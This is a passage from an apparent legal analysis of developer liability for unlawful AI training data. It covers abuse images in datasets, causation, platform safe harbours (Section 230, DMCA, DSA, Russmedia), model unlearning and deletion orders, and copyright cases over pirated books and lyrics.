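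The Supreme Court dealt with that problem in *Paroline v. United States* (2014). Doyle Paroline had possessed two images of a woman known as Amy, who asked him to pay her entire losses of nearly $3.4 million. The Court accepted that she could never show what difference one possessor among thousands had made, and that requiring that proof would leave her with nothing. It told judges to award an amount that reflects the defendant's relative role. The ruling concerns restitution in criminal cases, so a civil court need not follow it. In a civil suit, the developer would argue that a copy stored on a server and never opened by a person played a very small role. The survivor would answer that learning of another copy is itself an injury.

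If the harm comes from an image that the model generated, the victim has more to prove. She must show that her photograph was online when the developer downloaded the links, that it passed the developer's filters, that the abusive image came from this developer's model and not another, and that her photograph affected the output.

The Tennessee case shows how hard it can be even to identify the model. The March complaint attributed the images of the first three plaintiffs to an app that ran on Grok. The amended complaint adds that the app relied on Stability AI's tools. Both may be true if the app used several models, but the plaintiffs will have to show which one made the images. They must also identify the version, because the allegation about illegal training data concerns the early Stable Diffusion models. If the app used a later version, the contents of the early dataset may be irrelevant.

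Courts in cases about toxic chemicals often deal with the last link, whether the exposure made a difference, by comparing rates. Let *r*₁ be the rate at which the model produces abusive images and *r*₀ the rate at which it would have done so without the illegal training images. The probability that the illegal images were responsible for a given output is then roughly

(*r*₁ − *r*₀) / *r*₁.

Suppose the model produces 60 abusive images in response to a thousand test prompts, and a version trained without illegal images produces 50. The probability that the illegal training images caused any one of the 60 is 10/60, or about 17%, well below the 50% that a claimant normally needs. It would reach 50% only if the illegal images doubled the rate. The 17% also reflects the effect of all the illegal images together, and her photograph is only one of them. The March plaintiffs' argument that sexual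 images of adults are enough to make a model dangerous suggests that *r*₀, the rate without illegal images, is high. That argument supports a claim that the developer should have removed all sexual content, but weakens a claim based on abuse images alone.

If the generated image shows her, however, the probability is close to one. A model trained without pictures of her would almost never produce her face by chance, so *r*₀ is close to zero. She would still have to rule out that the user uploaded a picture of her or trained the model further on such pictures. The company's logs may settle this for a closed model, but the developer has no logs when an open-weight model runs on the user's own computer.

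Court orders to disclose evidence would help most with the early links in the chain. Under the European directive, a claimant who makes her case plausible can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If a photograph is on a hash list, the developer could search its records for that hash without anyone viewing the picture. If the developer refuses a proper order, the court must presume that the product is defective unless the developer proves otherwise. American plaintiffs can obtain similar evidence through discovery, the exchange of documents before trial, but usually only after their complaint survives a motion to dismiss. The survivor in the August case may have to rely on the inference from X's terms to get past that motion.

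The directive also has two presumptions about causation. Once the claimant has proved a defect, the court presumes that it caused the harm if the harm is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, she need only show that a causal link is likely. Both presumptions could help a survivor who appears in a generated image, but not someone whose photograph is just one of billions in the training data, because she could not show that her picture in particular was likely to have affected any output.

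The developer can rebut either presumption, for example by showing that the model would have behaved the same way without the illegal images. The most direct method would be to train a second model without them and compare the results, but this would be expensive and might mean illegally generating abuse images. In an ordinary negligence case, the claimant has to prove causation and fails because of this difficulty, but once a presumption applies, the developer faces it instead.

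## Do platform safe harbours protect developers?

Legislators wrote Section 230 and similar safe harbours for companies that host forums, videos and shop listings, so a developer that invokes them must first show that it resembles such a host.

### The bargain with hosts

In 1995 a New York court ruled that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for an anonymous post accusing an investment firm of fraud. Prodigy removed offensive posts from its message boards, so the court treated it like a newspaper, which is responsible for what it prints. Its rival CompuServe, which didn't review what it carried, had won a similar case four years earlier. Congress did not want the law to punish services for moderating, so in 1996 it passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Safe harbours in US copyright law and EU law followed within a few years.

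The usual justification for safe harbours is that a host didn't choose the material, can't review all of it, and can take an item down once someone points it out. But a developer chooses its training data. Nobody who posted a photograph on a forum asked LAION to store it, and LAION's caption filter rejected most of the candidate images.

Neither a developer nor a host can review billions of images, but a developer is under less time pressure. Users expect their posts to appear at once, whereas a developer can delay training until its checks are finished. An overcautious developer also does less damage than an overcautious host. A host that fears liability may delete lawful posts and so silence the people who wrote them, which is a large part of the case for immunity. If a developer drops a lawful picture from its training set, the picture is still on the web.

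A dataset publisher can remove an item from at least its own copy of the dataset when told about it. Removal is much harder for a developer that has already trained a model on the item.

On this reasoning, a model hub deserves a host's immunity, while a developer has little claim to it. But courts apply the wording of each statute, which sometimes leads to a different result.

### Section 230

Under Section 230, no online service or user can be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. This protection is stronger than an ordinary safe harbour because a warning doesn't end it. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), AOL was immune even though the victim of a hoax had repeatedly told it about the posts.

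*Platform responsibility in the European Union* lists federal criminal law and certain intellectual property and sex trafficking claims as exceptions to the immunity. A federal prosecutor can therefore charge a platform with knowingly distributing CSAM. But in *Doe v. Bates* (2006), a federal court in Texas held that the criminal law exception doesn't extend to victims' civil suits, and dismissed a section 2252A claim against Yahoo over abuse pictures in a Yahoo group. The immunity could also block a survivor's suit under Masha's Law if her claim is about what the defendant published.

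If she sues a closed developer for copying and keeping her photograph, Section 230 should not apply, because she isn't complaining that it published anything. Claims about what the model generates are harder to classify. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) argues that a basic generative model is unlikely to be immune in many cases, because it produces new content instead of passing on someone else's. Justice Gorsuch and the law's two drafters have suggested the same. But some commentators argue that a model's output derives from what other people wrote, and courts have protected Google's automatic summaries of search results on similar grounds.

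Henderson and colleagues conclude that protection depends on how the model works. A model that only quotes existing text is the most likely to be immune. For image models, this leads to a perverse result. A developer whose model reproduced a victim's photograph exactly could argue that someone else had provided it, but a developer whose model made a new picture of her could not.

xAI could try a version of this argument against the Tennessee plaintiffs, since a user supplied their photographs. However, courts deny immunity to a service that contributed whatever made the content unlawful. By the plaintiffs' own account their yearbook pictures were innocent until Grok altered them, so the argument should fail. Claims about a product's design may also avoid Section 230 altogether. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind the court in San Jose, let two boys sue Twitter over a design that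 allegedly made it hard to report a sexual video of them.

Open-weight developers have a further reason to doubt that Section 230 protects them. It covers services that give several users access to a server, which may exclude a model running on someone's own computer. Henderson and colleagues point out that a trivial change, such as letting the model check the time online, could bring it back within the definition. It would be odd for a survivor's rights to depend on such a small technical difference.

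LAION, the dataset publisher, has a good defence. Its list of links and captions is mostly information that other people provided, and courts have long applied the immunity to people who select and link to such material. LAION produced the scores itself, but they don't make a picture illegal. The defence would cover only the publication of the list, not LAION's own downloads.

Model hubs have the strongest claim to protection. Henderson and colleagues think a company that hosts only other people's models is likely to be immune even when users chat with those models on its site, though the models' creators may not be. Recommending a model could be riskier. In 2024 the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit revived a suit against TikTok over a child's death, holding that the app's recommendations were TikTok's own speech.

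### Section 512

Section 230 does not affect intellectual property law, so online services need a separate defence to copyright claims. Section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (1998) protects a service that stores material "at the direction of a user". The service must not know of the infringement or of facts that make it apparent, must not profit directly from infringement it can control, and must remove the material promptly after a proper notice. It must also register an agent to receive notices and close the accounts of repeat infringers where appropriate, but it doesn't have to search for infringing files.

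A developer that scrapes the web fails the basic requirement for safe harbour because it stores the files at its own direction rather than a user's. Safe harbours might protect it for storing files that customers upload to their accounts, but not for training on those files.

Section 512 has a separate safe harbour for services that refer people to infringing material through an index, pointer or link. The wording fits LAION's table of web addresses closely, although Congress had search engines in mind. A search engine can remove a link for all its users, but a dataset publisher can correct only its own file, and earlier downloads still contain the address. It is unclear whether a court would accept correcting the file as removal. As with Section 230, the publisher would need another defence for its own copying.

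The model hub fits the statute well. If a user uploads a collection of pirated books, the copyright owner can send a notice and the hub can take the collection down. If the uploader objects, the hub must generally put it back within 14 working days unless the owner sues. A hub keeps its protection even if it knows in general that some uploads are pirated, because courts require knowledge of particular items. A hub that meets the conditions owes no damages, even for helping others to infringe (contributory infringement).

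*On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (2024) notes that all this applies only to copyright. Someone who took an intimate picture of herself normally owns the copyright and can use the procedure to have it removed. A survivor of child abuse usually can't, because the abuser took the photograph. Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act has also required platforms built around user content to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request, but this duty doesn't give them a defence.

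### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives hosts a single safe harbour for all kinds of illegal content. Article 6, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter II*, protects a service that stores information at a user's request if it has no actual knowledge of illegal content, or removes it quickly after finding out. In a claim for damages, the host must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. A victim seeking compensation therefore has less to prove than a prosecutor, and the test is closer to whether a careful host would have noticed the illegality.

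Hosts must let people report illegal content. Allen & Overy's *Layer two* explains that a notice counts as actual knowledge of an item if it would enable a diligent host to identify the illegality. A notice that a file matches a hash list would easily qualify. A notice claiming that an adult never agreed to have her picture published might not, because the host can't tell from the file whether she agreed.

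*Communication Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it contentious whether general-purpose AI models fall within the DSA's definitions. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) quotes a legal commentator who regards this as a loophole because developers escape platforms' duties. But developers also lose platforms' immunity. Neither a closed developer that gathers its own training data nor a dataset publisher stores that data at a user's request. The DSA has no separate safe harbour for links, so LAION would be worse off than under American law. The position in India seems to be similar for what a model writes, since *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* considers the country's safe harbour unlikely to cover an operator whose model composes the statement.

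A model hub stores other people's files at their request, but it can lose the protection if it does more than that. In June 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on Coyote, a driving app that rebroadcasts users' reports of roadside police checks. According to the court's press release, *Information society services* (2026), a host must have neither knowledge of the information nor control over it to keep the protection. A service has control if its algorithm determines whether, how and in what order of priority it rebroadcasts the information. The case arose under the e-Commerce Directive, the DSA's predecessor, but Sousa (2026), in *Grand Chamber clarifies age verification obligations, the country-of-origin principle and intermediary liability*, expects the ruling to influence how the two sets of rules develop together.

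De Bandt's *Joined cases WebGroup (C-188/24) and Coyote (C-190/24)* interprets the ruling to mean that a platform must do more than categorise or index content to lose the safe harbour. A model hub should therefore keep its protection if it sorts models by task or date, but may lose it if it promotes certain models in its own commercial interest.

Hubs also run some of the models they store. *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025) describes widgets on Hugging Face, switched on by default for public models, that let visitors generate images on a model's page. The uploader asked Hugging Face to store the weights, but nobody asked it to store the new picture the widget creates. A European court could reasonably shield the hub from liability for the weights but not for the picture, while an American court might shield it for both.

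### Russmedia and personal data

In Europe, even an ordinary host may now have no safe harbour for personal data. Someone posted an advertisement on Publi24, a Romanian classifieds site, that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and phone number. The site removed it within an hour of her complaint, but copies had already appeared elsewhere. A Romanian court awarded her €7,000, but a higher court reversed the award because the site was a host, according to Linklaters' *Does Russmedia mean indeterminate liability for online platforms?*.

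In December 2025 the Court of Justice sided with the woman on the main points of law. Korpisaari (2026) explains in *The CJEU's Russmedia Judgment* that an operator like Russmedia, the company behind Publi24, can be a joint controller with the user who posts the advertisement. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a controller is whoever decides why and how personal data are processed. The Court held that the hosting exemption can't limit a controller's duties.

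These duties begin before anyone complains. According to Keller's *In Russmedia Ruling, the GDPR Displaces Europe's Rules for Online Speech* (2026), a site that "knows, or ought to know" that users may post sensitive data must identify advertisements containing it before publication and check who is posting them. It must also take measures to stop other websites from copying them.

Verfassungsblog's *Judicial De-Simplification* (2025) quotes an early comment by Keller that the Russmedia ruling "effectively creates strict liability" for hosts whenever a claimant can present her complaint as a data protection claim. That is probably too strong. The Court required "appropriate" measures, and in an earlier case it held that controllers owe damages only for fault, which courts presume unless the controller disproves it. The ruling therefore replaces the knowledge standard for hosts with a due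 diligence standard and puts the burden of proof on the defendant.

It is unclear how many hosts the Russmedia ruling affects. Some lawyers would confine it to marketplaces, or to harmful sexual content. Keller sets out several such arguments in *Seven Arguments for Limiting Russmedia's Reach in European Courts* (Tech Policy Press) and finds little support for them in the judgment. The Court relied partly on Publi24 classifying the advertisements, allowing anonymous posting and reserving broad rights to reuse content, and a model hub may well do all three.

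If Russmedia applies to hubs, a collection like NudeNet would be almost impossible to host. The hub would have to show that hundreds of thousands of strangers had consented to the use of their pictures, or find another legal ground for each. The ruling matters less to dataset publishers and developers that gather their own data, because they decide what to do with it and so are already controllers. But it could reduce the data available to them, since a forum that took the duty to prevent copying seriously would have to block crawlers such as CCBot.

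### What removal means after training

Suppose the survivor proves that her photograph was in a company's training set and asks the company to remove it. The company can easily delete the file, which ends its possession of the photograph but does not change the model.

Retraining the model from scratch without the photograph is the surest way to remove its influence, but it costs about as much as the original training. In *No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training*, Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026) suggest saving the weights at frequent intervals, so that the developer could return to the last version saved before the unlawful source was added and continue training on clean data.

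This works if a developer trains on one source after another. Developers usually shuffle their data, however, and illegal images are then scattered throughout. If *k* illegal images are randomly placed among *N*, the first will come up on average after about

*N* / (*k* + 1)

images. With the 2,236 links that LAION removed and a dataset of 5.5 billion, that is about 2.5 million images, or less than 0.05% of the way through. Going back that far is hardly different from starting again. For a single photograph the developer would save half the work on average.

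Machine unlearning is a cheaper method that adjusts the weights of a finished model to remove the influence of particular items. It is difficult to verify that nothing remains, and further training can sometimes bring the material back. Many methods also need the items themselves to work out which weights to change. This is only awkward for pirated books, but for abuse images the developer would have to keep and process files that the law requires it to delete.

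An output filter blocks unwanted results without changing the model's weights. It is useful for a closed model, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can switch it off. Withdrawing a model also works only if the model is closed.

Utsunomiya and colleagues argue that no later fix cancels liability for the training itself. For the sake of argument they assume that the fix works perfectly, so that

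*P*\*(*y* | *x*) = *P*(*y* | *x*)

for every prompt *x* and output *y*, where *P*\* describes the repaired model and *P* one retrained without the disputed data. Even then, they maintain, the developer is liable because the unlawful act was the copying, which was complete once it had saved the file. A thief who returns what he stole may get a lighter sentence, but he has still committed theft.

They add that the weights remain an unlawful copy as long as someone can recover the work from them. This is hard to reconcile with their assumption that the repaired model behaves exactly like one that never saw the work, because no prompt will recover the work from such a model. Courts also disagree about whether a model's weights are unlawful copies. DWF's *Tech Data Insights* (2025) reports that a British court, in a case brought by the picture agency Getty Images, held that they are not, contrary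 to the Munich ruling on song lyrics.

The argument about the completed act is better, but it depends on the liability standard. Utsunomiya and colleagues are writing about copyright, where infringement doesn't depend on knowledge or carelessness. If the copying was unlawful, deleting the file later can only reduce what the developer owes. Under a knowledge standard, an American developer that unknowingly stored an abuse image has not yet committed the offence of possession, and may well avoid committing it by deleting the image promptly after a warning. Under a due diligence standard, later fixes can't make up for careless screening before training, but ignoring a warning afterwards would be a new failure of care.

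### Orders to delete a model

Utsunomiya and colleagues also want remedies to apply to the model itself, since a company that only deletes the files keeps what it gained from them. This argument is convincing for pirated books, which can noticeably improve a language model, but less so for abuse images, which add almost nothing to a model's value. In the latter case, destroying the model would be a punishment, and its severity would depend on the model's worth rather than on how much the victims had suffered.

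The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has obtained such orders. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, which it accused of misleading users about face recognition and keeping the pictures of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those pictures and the face recognition models it had developed with users' photos. WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, accepted a similar order in 2022 over data it had collected from children without their parents' consent, as did the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023 over face recognition in its shops. All three companies settled, so the orders don't show what a court would impose on a developer that fought the case.

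These companies had also dealt directly with the people whose data they used. A developer that scrapes the web has usually promised nothing to the people whose data it collects, which makes deception hard to prove. The FTC could instead call the practice unfair. It would have to show substantial harm that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition didn't outweigh. This test is rather like Judge Hand's. The FTC would have an easier case against a developer that advertised its data as clean but never screened it.

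European authorities have a wider range of options. Opinion 28/2024 of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, covers models built from unlawfully processed personal data. An authority may fine the developer, temporarily restrict the processing or order the developer to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If partial erasure isn't possible, it may order the deletion of the whole dataset, the model or both, if that is proportionate. It can consider the seriousness of the breach, the risk to the people concerned, the cost, and whether retraining would solve the problem. One unlawfully used family photo would therefore rarely justify deleting a model, but a model's ability to reproduce intimate pictures of identifiable people might well justify it.

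The EDPB also says that the GDPR doesn't apply to the use of an unlawfully trained model if the developer can demonstrate that the model is anonymous and that using it involves no personal data. In that case the earlier breach should not affect the model's use, though the developer can still be fined for the training. This is compatible with the view that a completed breach can't be undone, but it gives developers a reason to remove personal data from a model afterwards.

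If personal data remain in the model, a company that obtains the model from someone else has duties of its own. Authorities should ask whether the company made an appropriate assessment of how the model was developed, including where the data came from and whether a court or authority had found a breach. The riskier the use, the more thorough the assessment should be. This is a due diligence standard for companies that never saw the training data. A business that downloads a model with secret training data may have little to examine beyond the developer's assurances, but one that picks an early version of Stable Diffusion can read Thiel's report.

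## How does copyright law treat pirated training data?

Copyright law comes closer to strict liability for training data than any other branch of law, and it has already led one developer to agree to pay $1.5 billion. Anyone who copies a protected work without permission infringes the copyright, even if they could not have known they lacked permission. Courts consider fault later, when they set damages or decide whether an exception covers the copying.

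### Liability without fault

In 1976 a New York judge held George Harrison liable for taking the tune of "My Sweet Lord" from the Chiffons' earlier hit "He's So Fine", even though the judge believed he had done it subconsciously. The US Copyright Act says "anyone" who violates an owner's exclusive rights is an infringer, and that part of the Act doesn't mention knowledge or care. Courts do require that the defendant did the copying, and didn't merely own the machine someone else used to do it. A developer that sends out a crawler easily meets that condition.

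Buying the data from someone else doesn't protect a developer from liability to the copyright owner either. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, trained a legal search engine on memos it had licensed from another company. That company had written the memos using headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters adds to court decisions in its Westlaw database (Sullivan and Seibel, 2025). Ross argued that it had infringed innocently, if at all. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the judge rejected that defence and several others. A federal appeals court upheld his ruling in September 2026. A developer in Ross's position may be able to recover its losses from the supplier.

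An infringer who acted innocently may pay less. In the United States, a copyright owner who registered the work in time can choose statutory damages, which don't require proof of loss. The court sets the amount per work within a range. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) gives that range as $750 to $30,000, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, which in practice includes reckless disregard of the owner's rights. The court can go down to $200 if infringers prove that they didn't know they were infringing and had no reason to believe they were. The last column applies these figures to 482,000 books, roughly the number in the Anthropic settlement described below.

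| Type of infringement | Statutory damages per work | For 482,000 works |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent | As little as $200 | $96 million |
| Ordinary | $750 to $30,000 | $362 million to $14.5 billion |
| Wilful | Up to $150,000 | Up to $72.3 billion |

The highest figure is 750 times the lowest, so fault can greatly change the damages a developer owes, even though it doesn't affect whether the developer is liable. The innocent rate is in effect a partial due diligence defence that the developer must prove. Few developers would qualify, because the reduction is generally unavailable if the owner's copies carried a copyright notice, as most books do.

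The rule is more generous for staff of nonprofit educational institutions, libraries and archives, who owe no statutory damages for copying that they reasonably believed to be fair use. A university that builds a dataset might benefit, but a nonprofit association of volunteers might not. Under German law, a court can order even an infringer who was not at fault to stop, but it awards damages only for intent or negligence.

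### Pirated books in American courts

Most American cases about AI training depend on fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. According to Clifford Chance, courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the work. None explicitly covers where the defendant got the copy. In 1985 the Supreme Court ruled against a magazine that had printed extracts from a leaked manuscript of President Ford's memoirs, partly because the magazine had knowingly used a "purloined" copy. But in *Google v. Oracle* (2021) the Court doubted whether bad faith is relevant to fair use, so trial judges have had little guidance on pirated sources.

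Two judges in the same California district reached different answers within two days in June 2025. In the first case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Anthropic had bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. It had also downloaded more than seven million files from pirate libraries such as Library Genesis. Judge William Alsup held that training a language model on books was fair use, as was scanning the books Anthropic had paid for, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. He regarded the download as a separate act that the later training could not excuse. Anthropic later bought some of the books it had pirated, which he said would not cancel its liability but might reduce the damages.

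Anthropic faced a trial on damages and soon settled. The Associated Press's *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that the company will pay about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and that owners have claimed about 91% of them. The payment per book is roughly four times the ordinary minimum for statutory damages and 2% of the maximum for wilful infringement. Anthropic had millions of pirated files, but the settlement covers far fewer books because many files were duplicates and only books that their owners had registered in time qualify. Anthropic must destroy the pirated files but can keep the models it trained.

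A new judge gave final approval to the settlement on 20 July 2026. The first payments, about 70% of each award, should go out in the week of 23 November, according to the official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement. Two law firms have appealed over lawyers' fees, Law360 reported in *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on books from similar pirate libraries. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta and held that the books' source did not give the authors an "automatic win". He treated the download as a step towards training and judged the two together. He thought the source could still matter if it showed bad faith or if Meta's downloads had helped the pirate sites survive, but the authors had produced no evidence of that. The argument he thought most likely to succeed was that Llama would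 flood the market with competing books, but they had no evidence for that either. He did not decide a claim that Meta had passed on pieces of the books to others while downloading them through a file-sharing network.

The judges disagree about whether to judge the download separately from the training. Alsup's approach seems right for Anthropic's library, since the company kept books it had decided not to train on, and training hardly justifies those copies. Chhabria's approach fits better if a developer downloads a file, trains on it once and deletes it. In both cases the developer had picked a source it knew to be illegal, so neither judge had to consider a crawler that happens to collect a pirated novel from somebody's blog. Clifford Chance found that no American or European court had yet ruled on the substance of training with material scraped from the web, although most of the industry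 depends on such material.

Later cases have not settled the matter. The *Ross* appeal was the first American appellate ruling on training and fair use, but the court treated it as an "ordinary copyright case", according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*. Ross had used Westlaw's headnotes to build a rival tool. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court for protecting the headnotes at all and for narrowing fair use. The ruling offers little guidance on pirate libraries, because Ross never used one and its tool, unlike Claude or Llama, did not generate new text.

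A group of cases against OpenAI in New York is awaiting a decision on fair use. Copyright Alliance (2026), a lobby group for copyright owners, urged the judge to count the knowing use of pirated sources heavily against the company. Knowledge would then affect liability, but only to the developer's disadvantage, because a developer that didn't know its sources were pirated would still have to win on the other fair use factors.

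Music publishers have also sued Anthropic, in *Concord v. Anthropic*. They asked the judge to rule, without a trial, that the company infringed the lyrics of 499 songs both by training on them and in what Claude writes, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). In October 2026, the judge seemed open to fair use at one hearing, as Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reported, but nine days later she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery", according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. The case was undecided in early November.

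In a separate suit, the publishers allege that Anthropic took songbooks and sheet music from pirate libraries. They want $3 billion for some 20,000 songs, or $150,000 each, the maximum for wilful infringement. Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports that a judge dismissed their claims on 4 November but allowed them to try again.

### Helping others to infringe

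Only the person who makes a copy is strictly liable for it. The US Supreme Court has moved close to no liability for those who merely help. Sony and other music companies sued Cox Communications, an internet provider, for continuing to serve customers who downloaded songs illegally. According to *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), a firm working for the music companies sent Cox 163,148 notices in about two years. By Sony's count, Cox cut off 32 subscribers for infringement in that time and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of identified infringement. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion for 10,017 works, or nearly $100,000 per work.

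On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court reversed the judgment against Cox, holding that a company is liable for contributory infringement only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. The copyright owner can prove intent by showing that the company encouraged infringement, or that the service was tailored to infringement and had no substantial lawful use. Knowledge alone is not enough, however many notices the company receives. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, notes that the Court seems to have rejected the older test, under which a company was liable if it knew of an infringement and materially contributed to it.

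All nine justices thought Cox should win. But Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, objected that the majority had needlessly ruled out other grounds of liability, such as aiding and abetting. She also warned that internet providers now have little reason to meet the conditions of the section 512 safe harbour, since they are unlikely to need it. The Court left in place another form of liability, for companies that profit directly from infringement they have the right and ability to stop.

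Under the ruling, a dataset publisher's liability depends partly on whether the dataset contains copies of works or only links to them. Books3, a collection released in 2020, held the text of nearly 200,000 pirated books. Its publisher copied the books, and so would be strictly liable unless an exception applied. LAION-5B consists of links to images. The same rule would apply to the images LAION downloaded itself, but for copies that other people made using the list, an American court would ask whether LAION meant them to infringe. A list of billions of ordinary web pictures has lawful uses, so a claim over those copies would probably fail even if LAION knew that some of the pictures were pirated.

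*Cox* may protect developers too. The Congressional Research Service expects it to make AI companies harder to sue when their users generate infringing material. PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026) describes how the company argues in the lyrics case that its users cause Claude to produce lyrics. If the court agrees, Anthropic would only have helped users infringe, and the publishers would have to show that it intended Claude to be used this way. The argument can't apply to training, because users had no part in it.

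European law is much stricter about links. GS Media, a company that ran a Dutch website, had linked to leaked photographs from a *Playboy* shoot. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in 2016 that linking to an illegal copy infringes copyright if the person who posted the link knew, or ought to have known, that the copy was illegal. If the link was posted for profit, courts presume this knowledge unless the defendant disproves it, because they expect a business to check. A company that sold access to a list like LAION's would therefore face a due diligence standard and bear the burden of proof, while a nonprofit would avoid the presumption.

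### How exceptions treat illegal sources

Several countries have copyright exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works, but the exceptions differ greatly in how they treat pirated sources. One developer's crawler might pick up a pirated novel from a blog without anyone noticing, while another developer might deliberately download the same novel from Library Genesis.

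The EU's 2019 copyright directive has two such exceptions. One covers scientific research by universities and similar bodies, and the other covers everyone, including companies, unless the owner has reserved the right to mine the work. Both apply only to works the developer can lawfully access, and under the directive's recitals, this includes material "freely available online". The crawler's developer could argue that the novel is freely available because anyone can read the blog it is on. But the Court of Justice has refused to extend older exceptions to pirated sources. It held in 2014 that the exception for private copying doesn't cover copies made from illegal sources, and in 2017 it took a similar view of streaming pirated films. It reasoned that allowing illegal sources would encourage piracy.

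If the Court interprets lawful access in the same way, neither developer can use the exceptions, even though the first one knew nothing. That would be strict liability for something no crawler can check. A court might prefer to ask whether the illegality was apparent, as in the case about links, but the directive doesn't mention knowledge. The EU's voluntary code of practice for AI developers is more practical and concentrates on known pirate sites.

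The appeal in *Kneschke v. LAION* didn't answer this question, because the stock agency itself had put the photograph online as a watermarked preview. But the case shows how an exception can shift the burden of taking care to the copyright owner. The lower court thought the agency's terms, written in ordinary language, would count as a reservation of rights, but the appeal court held that software could not have acted on them in late 2021, when LAION collected the picture. Clifford Chance notes that a court might decide differently about today's technology, which can read such terms quite well. A Dutch court was stricter still, holding that a publisher that had blocked only certain named AI crawlers had not reserved its rights against the others.

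The lower court in Hamburg also accepted that LAION could rely on the research exception, which copyright owners can't opt out of. The exception covers building a dataset as well as training on it, even if others use the dataset commercially. A company can therefore benefit from a dataset it could not lawfully have made itself, though it still needs an exception for its own downloads.

Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 expressly covers pirated sources. Section 244 allows copying for computational data analysis, including by companies, and a contract can't override this right. The developer must have lawful access, so it may not get around a paywall. The exception still applies if the source copy turns out to be illegal, as long as the developer didn't know. If the copy came from a "flagrantly infringing online location", meaning an obvious pirate site, the developer must also show that it could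 not reasonably have known what kind of site it was.

So Singapore has a knowledge standard for ordinary websites and a due diligence standard for pirate sites. This protects the crawler's developer, at least until someone tells it about the novel, but not the developer that went to Library Genesis. The division is sensible because recognising a pirate library takes far less effort than checking the rights to every page on the web. But it depends on courts agreeing on which sites are flagrant. A large forum where users post both their own pictures and other people's would be a hard case.

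Japan's exception doesn't depend on where the copy came from. Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act allows anyone to use a work, as far as necessary, if the purpose is not for a person to enjoy the ideas or feelings it expresses. Analysing a novel to train a model normally qualifies. The exception doesn't apply if the use would unreasonably harm the owner's interests. In 2024 a government advisory body published guidance, which doesn't bind the courts, saying that developers should strictly avoid collecting data from sites that they know to carry pirated works. Collecting from such sites doesn't automatically make the training illegal, but it makes a court more likely to hold the developer responsible if the model later produces infringing material. Both developers could be within the law when they train, but the one that used Library Genesis runs a greater risk of liability for what its model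 generates.

### Whether a model contains copies

If a model's weights contain copies of the works it was trained on, anyone who distributes the model is also copying or distributing those works, and may be liable even if the training data came from a lawful source. In November 2025, two European courts considered whether weights contain such copies, and their rulings seemed to contradict each other.

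GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. Simple prompts had made ChatGPT reproduce them almost word for word. The court concluded that the lyrics must be stored in the model, even though nobody could find them there as separate files. It compared the weights to lossy compression, which makes a photo or song file smaller by storing a slightly imperfect version. The court held that this storage was a reproduction and that the exception for data mining didn't cover it, because memorising a song goes beyond analysing it. It also held OpenAI, rather than its users, responsible for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers.

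Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about training because it couldn't show that the training took place in Britain. It relied instead on a rule against importing or dealing in an "infringing copy", which applies only to defendants who know, or have reason to believe, that they are handling one. The judge accepted that a downloadable model could be an "article" under this rule, but she found that Stable Diffusion was not a copy because, on the evidence, its weights did not store the pictures Stability AI had trained it on. She therefore rejected the claim without needing to decide where or how the company had trained the model.

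The two courts had different evidence. The Munich court had lyrics that the model could reproduce, while nobody in London had shown that Stable Diffusion had memorised any particular photograph. Both results make sense if a model contains only the works it has memorised. Evidence from the American case *Kadrey* also fits this view. Meta's own expert tried to extract the plaintiffs' books from Llama and never got more than about 50 words at a time, although Meta had already trained the models not to repeat such text.

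But the courts do assess models differently. The London judge looked for stored copies, whereas the Munich judges inferred storage from the model's output. The Munich judges also disregarded the filters on the finished service and considered what the model itself could reproduce. In *Bartz*, Judge Alsup gave much more weight to filters. He assumed that Claude's models held compressed copies of the books, but nobody alleged that Claude had ever shown a user an infringing copy. On the Munich approach, a developer could infringe copyright by accident because a popular song appeared on thousands of web pages and the model memorised it. The developer could reduce this risk by removing duplicates, but if the model still memorised the song, the developer's care would be no defence.

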